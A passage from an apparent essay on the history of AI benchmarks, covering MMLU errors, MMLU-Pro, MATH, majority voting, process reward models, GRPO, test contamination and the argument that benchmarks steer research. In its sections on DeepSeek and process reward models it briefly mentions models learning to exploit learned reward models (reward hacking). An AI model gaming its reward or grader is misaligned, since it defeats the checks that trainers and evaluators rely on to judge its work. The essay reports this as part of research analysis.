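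Gema and colleagues showed that removing faulty questions can reorder models within a subject. On virology, the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th place to joint first, but it had been only three points behind the leader. Only 43 of the 100 sampled virology questions were sound, so on the sound questions alone, one more correct answer was worth over two points and could move a model several places. The scores changed much more, with the best models getting about 60% on virology with all questions included and over 90% on the sound ones.

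### Prompt wording and leaked answers

A model's score also depends on how the tester words the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed this in 2020, when UnifiedQA lost several points after they removed a marker from the end of its input. Wang and colleagues later tried 24 reasonable prompts on a range of models. MMLU scores typically varied by 4 to 5 points, and in one case by 10.98. The leading models of the time were about one point apart, so a developer could move up several places in the rankings by choosing a favourable prompt.

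The order of the options also affects scores. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Chujie Zheng and co-authors, which found that models tend to prefer certain answer letters regardless of the options' content. They also cite 2024 work by Norah Alzahrani and co-authors on how such small changes alter leaderboard rankings.

Contamination is harder to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 had memorised the questions by checking whether it scored higher in subjects whose questions were easier for it to predict word by word. It scored slightly lower in those subjects, which is reasonable evidence that it had not memorised the exam. This result does not apply to later models, whose developers collected training data after the questions and answers were public.

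Gema and colleagues found that in MMLU's professional law and formal logic sections, some models agreed with the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. They called this possible evidence of memorisation. It is suggestive at most, because a badly worded question can still have an obvious intended answer.

### MMLU-Pro

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro as a harder, cleaner version of MMLU. They first ran eight small models on MMLU and dropped 5,886 questions that more than four of the models answered correctly. This resembles the adversarial filtering used to build ImageNet-A, but the filter models were much weaker than the models MMLU-Pro was meant to rank, so the filtering is less likely to have distorted the ranking of the top models.

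They then added science and mathematics problems from three other sources and had GPT-4 Turbo write extra wrong options, for up to ten options per question. Among the questions from MMLU alone, human reviewers removed 1,953 supposedly wrong options that were correct and 350 questions whose marked answer was wrong. The finished test has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects.

MMLU-Pro separated models better than MMLU at first. GPT-4o scored 72.6% and GPT-4 Turbo 63.7%, a gap of about 9 points, compared with about 2 on MMLU. Changing the prompt usually moved MMLU-Pro scores by only about 2 points. Writing out its reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro and by 1.5 on MMLU, which suggests that the newer questions depend more on working through a problem and less on recall.

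MMLU-Pro lasted less than two years as a test of leading models. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 90.1%. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from version 4.0 of its widely quoted index, which combines several benchmarks. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, top models had largely mastered the test, possibly because its questions had appeared in their training data or because the models had been tuned to it.

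Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes version 5.0 of the company's index, lists MMLU-Pro among its "legacy evaluations" and does not list the original MMLU. Vals AI, another testing company, has stopped running MMLU-Pro on new models because scores have saturated. In the final table of its *MMLU Pro*, dated 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 is first with 92.38% and the fiftieth model has 86.04%.

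It is unclear how much of the remaining 8 points a better model could gain. Gema and colleagues found that some of MMLU's errors remain in MMLU-Pro. But experts who reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes for Wang and colleagues attributed only 2% of them to the answer key.

Researchers still use the questions. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses the full set to compare ways of judging how far to trust a model's answer. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) adds more wrong options to make the questions harder and studies how this changes a model's internal activity.

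### Global-MMLU and other languages

Developers often test models in other languages by running MMLU through translation software, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The translated exam is odd because many of its questions are about the United States. For *Global MMLU* (2024), Singh, Romanou and colleagues had 200 people label 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject. The labelers judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe.

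The labellers marked 68% of humanities questions as culturally specific, but only about 3% of those in science and mathematics. They marked every question in the "moral scenarios" subject this way, partly because the questions ask for a judgement by US moral standards. Cultural specificity is a serious fault when a developer uses the translated questions to show that a model serves people in Nigeria or Indonesia, but not when the test measures American school and professional knowledge.

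Global-MMLU covers 42 languages and lets testers score the culturally specific questions separately. Professional translators corrected 14 of the translations, volunteers worked on 11 more, and 16 came from software alone. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models and found that the order changed more on the culturally specific questions than on the rest.

Models have more room to improve on translated versions of MMLU than on the English original, at least in languages with little written text online. *LAG-MMLU* reports that o1 scored 92.8% in English, 88.8% in Latvian and 70.8% in Giriama, a language of coastal Kenya, on the same questions. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 81.0% in English and 41.0% in Giriama. Artificial Analysis still runs Global-MMLU-Lite, a shorter version of Global-MMLU, on current models, though the results don't count towards its index.

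## 2021 onward: the MATH dataset and its part in training models to reason

MMLU has only a few hundred mathematics questions, and a model answers them by picking a letter. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a harder test in which the model has to produce the answer itself. Researchers soon used MATH to develop new methods as well as to compare models. Some of those methods led to today's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

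### Competition problems with one checkable answer

MATH contains 12,500 problems from American school competitions such as the AMC and the harder AIME, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects (prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus) and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Each comes with a worked solution that ends in a single boxed answer.

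A problem of the same kind would be to count the three-digit numbers whose digits add up to 4. If the first digit is 4, there is one (400). If it is 3, there are two (310 and 301). If it is 2, there are three, and if it is 1, there are four, so the answer is 10.

A program marks each solution by comparing the contents of the box with the reference answer. It ignores spaces and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, but it gives no partial credit and does not check the working. A model would therefore get full marks if it counted the ways of choosing three digits from 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which has nothing to do with the question but also gives 10.

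The best of the first models tested on MATH was OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 6.9% after extra training on mathematics. It solved about 15% of the level 1 problems and 4% of those at level 5. The full GPT-3, over 100 times larger, scored 5.2% after seeing eight problems with their answers. Making GPT-2 write out a full solution before its answer lowered its score to 5.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that early mistakes derailed the rest of the solution.

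For comparison, six university students each tried 20 problems in an hour without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18, missing the others only because of arithmetic slips. With just 20 problems per student, these scores are rough, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points for the first student and 7 for the medallist.

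Larger models scored only slightly higher on MATH. Between the smallest and largest GPT-2, a fifteenfold increase in parameters raised the score from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that at that rate, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, when GPT-3 had about 10¹¹. They concluded that progress would need "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community".

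MATH was released with AMPS, a training set meant to help researchers raise their models' scores. AMPS contains over 100,000 exercises from the teaching site Khan Academy and about 5 million computer-generated problems. After training on it, a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters did as well on MATH as a GPT-3 model 130 times its size.

### The 2021 forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of both MATH and MMLU, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. The table shows their central forecasts for 30 June 2022 and the actual best scores.

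| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with deliberately misleading changes to the images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% chance. Steinhardt had been surprised by how much progress the forecasters expected on MATH, especially their forecast of 52% for 2025. Steinhardt (2022) said in the abstract of a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, that progress on MATH was much faster than predicted.

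The forecasters missed by so much partly because of luck. Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due. The best published score until then was 6.9%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. A forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, is better evidence that people underestimated the pace of progress. The group had put the chance of a score above 50% by 2026 at only about one in four.

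When forecasters made their predictions in 2021, researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, mostly without having them write out their working. Forecasters could infer little from those results about how an untried method might perform, so a wider range would have been sensible. The next round of forecasts, for mid-2023, was more accurate. Steinhardt published his own in July 2022, and the result, 69.6%, fell near the middle of his range. The crowd forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was about as accurate.

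The longer forecasts were still too low. The best score had reached 94.8% by 1 January 2025, according to Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. People who know this history still make the same kind of error. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete by the end of the year, and by early March the forecast already looked too conservative.

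### Voting over many attempts

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) presented in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They made Minerva by further training PaLM, a general language model, on 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from scientific papers and web pages with formulas. They showed it four worked examples with each MATH problem so that it would write out its own working.

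They then sampled many solutions to each problem and chose the most common final answer, a method called majority voting. Suppose a model tries the three-digit problem ten times. Four solutions give 10, the correct answer, three give 15 because they allow the first digit to be 0, and the others give 9, 12 and 16. A single attempt has a 40% chance of being right, but the vote selects 10. Voting helps because there are many ways to go wrong, so wrong answers tend to differ. It fails if one wrong answer is more common than the right one. The method needs no answer key, but it does need short final answers that a program can compare.

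The next table separates the effects of size, mathematical training and voting on MATH scores.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Hendrycks and colleagues were right that increasing model size alone would not be enough. Making PaLM almost 70 times larger added only 7 points to its MATH score, and the smallest Minerva model scored higher than the largest PaLM. But training on more mathematical text, having models write out their working and letting them make repeated attempts produced most of the improvement, and these methods were simpler than their call for algorithmic advances suggests.

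Lewkowycz and colleagues used MATH almost entirely to test Minerva. The four worked examples in the prompt came from MATH's training split, but training Minerva on the rest of that split did not improve its score.

Minerva's developers also checked how often the model reached the right answer through faulty or incomplete reasoning. They read the 62-billion-parameter version's solutions to 100 problems and estimated that this was true of 8% of its correct answers. At level 5 the estimate was 30%, though they had sampled only 20 problems from each level.

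### Grading each step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tried to catch such faults with reward models, which score another model's output. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right, while a process reward model learns to judge each step.

A program can label the outcome of a MATH solution by checking the final answer, but labelling each step requires people. OpenAI had human labellers read solutions to about 12,000 MATH problems and mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To make the labelling more useful, OpenAI mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but that its process reward model at the time rated highly.

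The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. A solution with steps rated 0.99, 0.95 and 0.96 scores 0.90. If the middle step is rated 0.30 instead, the score drops to 0.29.

Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models by having a model based on GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. Each reward model then picked one solution, and a program checked its answer. The process reward model's choices were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 69.6% for majority voting. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than voting.

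The reward models in that comparison had learned from different sets of solutions, so it was not a fair test of the two kinds of label. In a smaller experiment with identical solutions, process labels still did clearly better. The process reward model also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, scoring 72.9% against 63.8% for the outcome reward model. These results strongly supported process labels, at least for choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions.

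The project also produced the version of MATH that most researchers now use. The team moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set to avoid collecting too many solutions to the same training problems. It kept the other 500, chosen at random, as a test set now called MATH-500. This subset takes less compute to run than the full test but is less precise. For a model that solves 95% of such problems in the long run, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a one-point gap between two leading models could easily be due to chance.

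The step labels used to train process reward models are expensive. Researchers found ways to produce them automatically, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a learned judge can still be wrong in ways that the model under training can exploit. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that process reward models also typically did poorly on problems harder than those in MATH and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

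### From reward models to automatic checks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earn a higher reward more likely. The reward can come from a reward model or from a program that checks the final answer. The second kind is called a verifiable reward. MATH suits training with verifiable rewards because every problem has a checkable answer.

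The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach popular with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model would do on each question. GRPO instead compares several of the model's attempts at the same question, which takes much less computing power. DeepSeek used only questions from GSM8K and MATH in this stage of training. The model improved by about 5% on both tests, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

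In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues applied GRPO to a far larger model. Their first version, R1-Zero, learned without human-written reasoning. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers. During training it began to write longer solutions, check its own work and try other approaches. Its output mixed languages and was hard to read, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes. The final R1 model therefore alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected examples.

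*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) explains why DeepSeek decided against process reward models. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also expected the model to learn to exploit a learned reward model, known as reward hacking. For the same reason, R1-Zero used no learned reward model for final answers either.

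OpenAI's 2023 results had suggested the opposite approach, but the two findings are compatible. Step labels helped OpenAI pick the best of many finished solutions, while DeepSeek needed a reward that would remain reliable throughout a long training run that optimized the model to increase it.

### One training update

Suppose the model writes five solutions to the three-digit problem. One ends in 10, two in 15, one in 9 and one in 12. The checking program gives a reward of 1 to the first and 0 to the rest, so the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. GRPO turns each reward into an "advantage", which measures how much better the solution did than the others in its group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula:

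Advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

- For the right solution: (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2
- For each wrong solution: (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5

Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token in the right solution more likely and every token in the wrong solutions less likely. The push towards the right solution is four times as strong as the push away from each wrong one. All tokens in a solution share the same advantage, so training discourages even the good early steps of a wrong solution, and it reinforces every step of a lucky solution that reaches 10 by choosing three digits out of five. Over thousands of problems, sound reasoning should be rewarded more often than luck.

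A limit called clipping keeps each change small. With a typical limit of 20%, if a token starts with a probability of 10%, the update stops pushing that probability up once it reaches 12%. DeepSeek's version also penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

If all five of the model's solutions to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops such groups from training. A problem helps only if it is hard enough that the model sometimes fails and easy enough that it sometimes succeeds. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's 2024 model scored 82.9% on GSM8K and 46.8% on MATH, so MATH probably gave it more groups with both right and wrong answers.

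The formula also gives some problems more weight than others. If four of the five solutions had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of only +0.5, and the wrong one −2. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias towards questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. These include some of the hardest questions, on which a rare success is especially useful.

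### Contamination and random rewards

MATH's problems were on the web before Hendrycks and colleagues collected them, so models were likely to see them in training. Early checks found little sign of this. Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 problems that Minerva solved confidently, searched for them in the mathematical web pages it was trained on, and found none. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems and saw no clear drop in accuracy. Lightman and colleagues saw no obvious memorisation in their models, but said they could not rule out subtler forms.

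The evidence against some later models is much stronger. Researchers gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026).

In 2025 Shao and co-authors trained the same Qwen model with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. This is strange because random rewards push towards right and wrong solutions equally often, so their effects should cancel out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that even rewarding wrong answers noticeably raised the Qwen model's score. The same treatment barely changed a Llama model's score or lowered it.

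One possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the training taught the model no mathematics but made it more likely to recall answers it had already seen. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined questions that the model answered correctly only after such training. The model also became better at completing these questions from a fragment when they came from MATH-500, but not when they came from LiveMathBench, a newer test.

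Shao and co-authors proposed that clipping was responsible. Clipping affects common and rare tokens differently, so even random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits. Qwen's mathematics models often reason by writing computer code, a habit that helps them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that training with clipping and random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Checking the Checkers* also cites evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

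Part of the gain may have come from learning the prompt format rather than from better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the Qwen model's score before training depended heavily on how the prompt was formatted, and that the usual test probably underestimated what the model could already do.

Contamination best explains the contrast between MATH-500 and AIME 2025, but it would not explain gains in models that had never seen the problems. The experiments used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so the dispute remains open. A higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen model is weak evidence that a new training method works unless researchers also compare the method with random rewards and test it on newer problems and other models. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards produced steady gains, so the finding does not discredit verifiable rewards in general.

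### The copyright takedown

The education company Art of Problem Solving (2025) sent a takedown notice on 2 January to Hugging Face, the website from which many researchers downloaded MATH. The company had compared the dataset with Alcumus, its online practice system, and found that over 10,000 of the 12,500 problems were nearly identical to problems in Alcumus. Some of these were competition problems that the company had permission to use, and its staff had written others. The company said its staff had also written all the solutions, and it called the dataset "entirely pirated".

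Hendrycks and colleagues had disclosed the connection in their paper, which says that many of the problems can be collected from the company's website and that their difficulty levels follow the company's. The paper does not mention permission to republish the solutions.

Hugging Face disabled access to the dataset, according to a notice on its *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset*. Some testing software stopped working because it downloaded the problems from that official page. The interruption was short, and the benchmark stayed in use. On 10 January, in an online discussion started by the user Chenxi622, a software contributor recommended another copy of the dataset, hosted by the research group EleutherAI.

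### MATH in late 2026 and the alternatives to it

MATH is now obsolete as a test of leading models. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI, a research organisation, that essentially every leading model had reached gold-medal level on the latest Mathematical Olympiad. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, an Epoch AI benchmark much harder than MATH. AI systems now also work on problems with no known answer. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

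How much of this progress depended on MATH is harder to say, because researchers had another problem set to work with. OpenAI released GSM8K later in 2021. One of its problems asks how many clips a girl sold in two months if she sold 48 in the first and half as many in the second. The answers are just as easy to check, and most of the methods described above worked on GSM8K too:

- The paper that introduced GSM8K trained models to judge whether solutions were correct, and Lightman and colleagues copied its method for their outcome reward models.
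- Majority voting had already brought PaLM to 74.4% on GSM8K before Minerva appeared.
- Uesato and co-authors compared process and outcome rewards on GSM8K in 2022. They found similar final accuracy, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the small number of step labels, not to the easier problems.
- DeepSeek trained its first GRPO model on both sets.

MATH's main advantage was its difficulty. Minerva raised the best score on GSM8K by only 4 points, from 74.4% to 78.5%, but on MATH by 43 points. If researchers had used only GSM8K, scores would have neared the maximum sooner, and it would have been harder to tell which methods worked.

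Without MATH, though, another group would probably have assembled a similar dataset within a year or two. Competitions had been publishing problems and answers for decades, and a later project automatically extracted more than 600,000 questions and answers from the Art of Problem Solving forum. If MATH accelerated AI, it was therefore by making such a dataset available sooner, probably by no more than a year or two.

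PRM800K depends on MATH more than any other work does, because all of its labels are for steps in solutions to MATH problems. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without step labels, using only a check on the final answer. Any competition with an answer key can supply that check.

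## 2021 and 2022: the argument that what gets measured gets researched

In several texts from 2021 and 2022, Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that a good benchmark can draw researchers to a problem they would otherwise ignore, so people who worry about AI should build benchmarks for the problems that worry them. That is a larger influence than MATH seems to have had, since researchers would probably have found competition problems to train on without it.

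In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) listed research problems in four areas of machine learning (ML): robustness to attacks and unusual events, monitoring for hazards, alignment of AI systems' goals with human values, and "systemic safety", which includes using AI against cyberattacks. They asked for new tests for several of these problems, including robustness benchmarks with events so unusual that even people struggle with them, and a growing set of tests for hazardous abilities that a new model might turn out to have.

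They wrote the paper for academics, many of whom, Hendrycks later explained, would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that permanently limits humanity's future. Omitting that discussion suited the strategy, because researchers can try to improve a benchmark score without sharing the fears of the people who built the benchmark.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that good datasets and benchmarks "spur large community research efforts". They considered a problem more tractable if it had measurable benchmarks on which researchers were making progress. Their example was anomaly detection, where they thought an early start had produced more mature techniques than would otherwise exist.

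Also in 2022, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, CAIS's first employee, wrote *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts for safety researchers. They recommended adopting the working habits of machine learning research, avoiding work that improves models' general capabilities, and paying attention to the institutions around AI systems. That year they also drafted CAIS's essay *Devising ML Metrics*, which begins "Metrics drive the ML field" and concludes that anyone who wants to influence the field must define the metrics for the problems they care about.

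*Unsolved Problems* uses the saying "what gets measured gets managed" to warn about AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as clicks and viewing time, at the expense of people's wellbeing. Hendrycks and colleagues also rely on researchers' tendency to pursue what is easily measured in their plan for benchmarks.

### The argument step by step

ImageNet-C illustrates how the process should work, though each step rests on an assumption. Hendrycks and Dietterich turned a vague goal, that image classifiers should cope with bad conditions, into a number, the mean corruption error. Papers that report this number are easy to compare, and a better result gives reviewers a reason to accept a paper, so researchers compete to improve it. Because they publish their methods, others can combine them, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with AugMix and DeepAugment.

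| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Someone turns a vague goal into a number | The number improves only if the ability that people care about improves |
| The number makes papers comparable and publishable | Researchers run the test in the same way, and reviewers value a better score |
| Researchers compete on the number | Many of them can afford to take part, and competing brings more reward than other work |
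| Methods accumulate | Researchers share their methods, and the methods also work outside the test |

The first and last assumptions are the hardest to check, because a score can rise whether or not the method works anywhere else.

Hendrycks and Woodside expected most benchmarks to fail. In their view, the qualities of a benchmark multiply, so one serious defect can ruin an otherwise good benchmark. For example, if six qualities are each rated 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, their product is 0.53. If one of them, ease of use, drops to 0.1, the product drops to 0.06. Researchers also prefer benchmarks that others already use, which turns a small early lead into a large one.

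### How to build a benchmark that researchers will use

Most of the essay is practical advice, such as that a test should have at least a few thousand questions so that researchers can reliably detect an improvement of 1%. Even 3,000 is barely enough, since the standard error for a model that gets half of them right is 0.9 points, though small differences are easier to detect when the models being compared answer the same questions.

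Hendrycks and Woodside advised benchmark designers to use a familiar metric, such as accuracy, with a clear lowest and highest value. They said the paper introducing a benchmark should report how well random guessing and people do, to help newcomers understand a score. They strongly advised reducing the results to one overall number, even for a test with very different parts, because some researchers will not bother to report eight numbers. They also advised against frequent updates, which make old and new scores hard to compare.

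Scores on a new benchmark should start low, because researchers will assume little is left to do if the best model already gets 90%. The benchmark's makers should therefore remove whatever current systems can already solve. They should also publish a simple baseline and a method that beats it, to show that progress is possible. In *Successful language model evals*, Wei similarly observed that people stopped using GLUE and SuperGLUE because scores rose too fast for new models to show big gains.

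The blogger shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, objects to the advice to make starting scores as low as possible. He or she argues that benchmark makers should instead think through all the ways to raise the score, because developers will eventually find the simplest. The two aims can conflict, as with ImageNet-A, where filtering against ResNet-50 lowered scores but made the ranking of models less reliable.

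A benchmark should be cheap to run, which usually means scoring it automatically. Human graders are expensive, and university researchers need ethics approval to use them. Hendrycks and Woodside also thought that relying on human judges shows that a benchmark's makers have no well-formed idea of good performance. That claim is too strong, since people can often recognise a useful report without being able to write down a rule for grading one.

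To make the benchmark easy to use, its makers should publish clean, well-documented code. They should usually avoid combining text, images and game-playing in one test, because few researchers have skills in all three. They should also check that company laboratories allow the software the benchmark needs.

MMLU follows nearly all of this advice, but it also shows a conflict within the advice. Correcting its faulty questions would break comparisons with old scores, while keeping them makes the highest achievable score unclear. ImageNet-C became popular even though its metric was unfamiliar and had no upper limit.

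Hendrycks and Woodside based much of their advice on benchmarks that had succeeded. They did not check whether benchmarks that researchers ignored lacked the same features, so their advice is plausible but untested.

### Speech recognition and ImageNet

The best historical case for the argument comes from speech recognition. For *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) interviewed 45 people about the history of AI research, including officials who had introduced formal testing to the field. In 1985 DARPA, the US defence research agency, had little money for speech recognition. Its programme manager Allen Sears proposed a competition in which researchers would run their systems on data they had not seen. The researchers with the most accurate system would win the grant, and all entrants would have to share their methods.

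The first competition, in 1987, compared a Carnegie Mellon University system of hand-written rules with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method, from BBN Technologies. The statistical system won narrowly that year and clearly the next, when five more teams took part. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but according to a BBN scientist, linguists had derided them as "dumb engineering".

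In this case, a single number was enough to settle a dispute that years of argument had failed to resolve. But DARPA also paid the winner and made competitors share their methods, so the case supports combining measurement with money and openness. It can't show how much measurement would have achieved alone.

ImageNet is the more famous case. In its 2012 competition, a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate over 10 percentage points lower than any competitor's. AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of a 1989 network, LeNet, but graphics cards allowed its developers to train a far larger version, with 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes AlexNet as the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

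In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson said that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning. He recalled that deep learning had carried a stigma, and that people had changed their minds only after seeing striking results on a test everyone understood.

The delay would arguably have been shorter, because researchers might soon have seen the same thing on another dataset. Koch and Peterson mention similar trends on other image datasets and in language processing, and researchers had begun using graphics cards to train neural networks in 2007.

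ImageNet also provided over a million labelled photographs for training, and AlexNet could not have learned so much without them. ImageNet-C and MMLU have no such training set, so any influence they have must come from measurement alone. ImageNet's success is therefore weaker evidence for test-only benchmarks than it first appears.

### What happened to other kinds of research

Koch and Peterson also analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 in 14 leading venues. They used keyword searches to estimate how fast researchers published on each of five approaches to AI. Work on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, while work on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

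They partly blame benchmarks. If a paper needs a record score to count as important, the safest career choice is to slightly improve the current best method. They give the "learning curve", a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, as an example of what the field lost. Researchers who had to publish one had a reason to develop methods that learn from little data. Tables showing only accuracy have largely replaced these graphs.

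The publication counts show when the field narrowed but not why. Computing power, large datasets and technology companies' spending all grew in the same period, and Koch and Peterson give each a large role. The abstract of their later version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarks and large neural networks as influencing each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and the networks excelled at it. Because the networks are hard to understand, researchers found it harder to judge them in any other way.

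This narrowing is a drawback of the process that Hendrycks wants to use. If researchers follow metrics, a new metric can redirect them, but they will also neglect whatever has no metric. *Unsolved Problems* gave an example from safety research. Most work on attacks against image classifiers assumed that the attacker could change an image only very slightly. Real attackers have no such limit. A malicious program, for example, only has to get past the detector and need not resemble a harmless one. Hendrycks and his colleagues accepted that simplified problems help progress, but advised researchers not to focus too much on any one of them.

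### Most benchmarks attract little use

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how unevenly researchers use datasets. They used Papers With Code, a website that catalogued research papers and their results, and examined 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

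Gini = (average difference in use between two datasets) / (2 × average use per dataset)

With Koch and colleagues' correction for small samples, the Gini coefficient is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, four datasets with 70, 10, 10 and 10 uses give 0.60, which was also the median across tasks by 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The increase was smaller in natural language processing.

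Researchers had plenty of alternatives to borrowed datasets. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use were made for that task, yet 57.8% of the papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use. Koch and colleagues think this lets a few powerful institutions influence what researchers study, but they said showing it was beyond their paper's scope. Their numbers show that researchers concentrate on a few datasets, but they don't show that those datasets attracted researchers to the subject.

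For *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) took 3,765 image and language benchmarks from the same website. Only 1,935 (51%) had results from at least three different times. Some of the others may have had results that nobody entered on the site, but 49% is a large enough share to suggest that publishing a benchmark often does little to get researchers to work on it.

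Ott and colleagues also examined how the best score changed over time on 654 of the more active benchmarks. Some benchmarks had several metrics, which gave 1,079 curves in all:

- 460 (43%) rose fairly steadily.
- 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off.
- 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat and then jumped.

Benchmark scores can level off because they are already near the maximum, because the technology has stalled or because researchers have lost interest. A sudden jump might come from years of work on the problem or from a general advance made elsewhere. The shape of the score curve therefore can't show whether the benchmark caused the progress.

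A widely used benchmark may also stop guiding research within a few years. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks for language models and classed 29 as saturated, with older ones more likely to be. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided it by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, and calculated an index:

Saturation index = e^(−R²)

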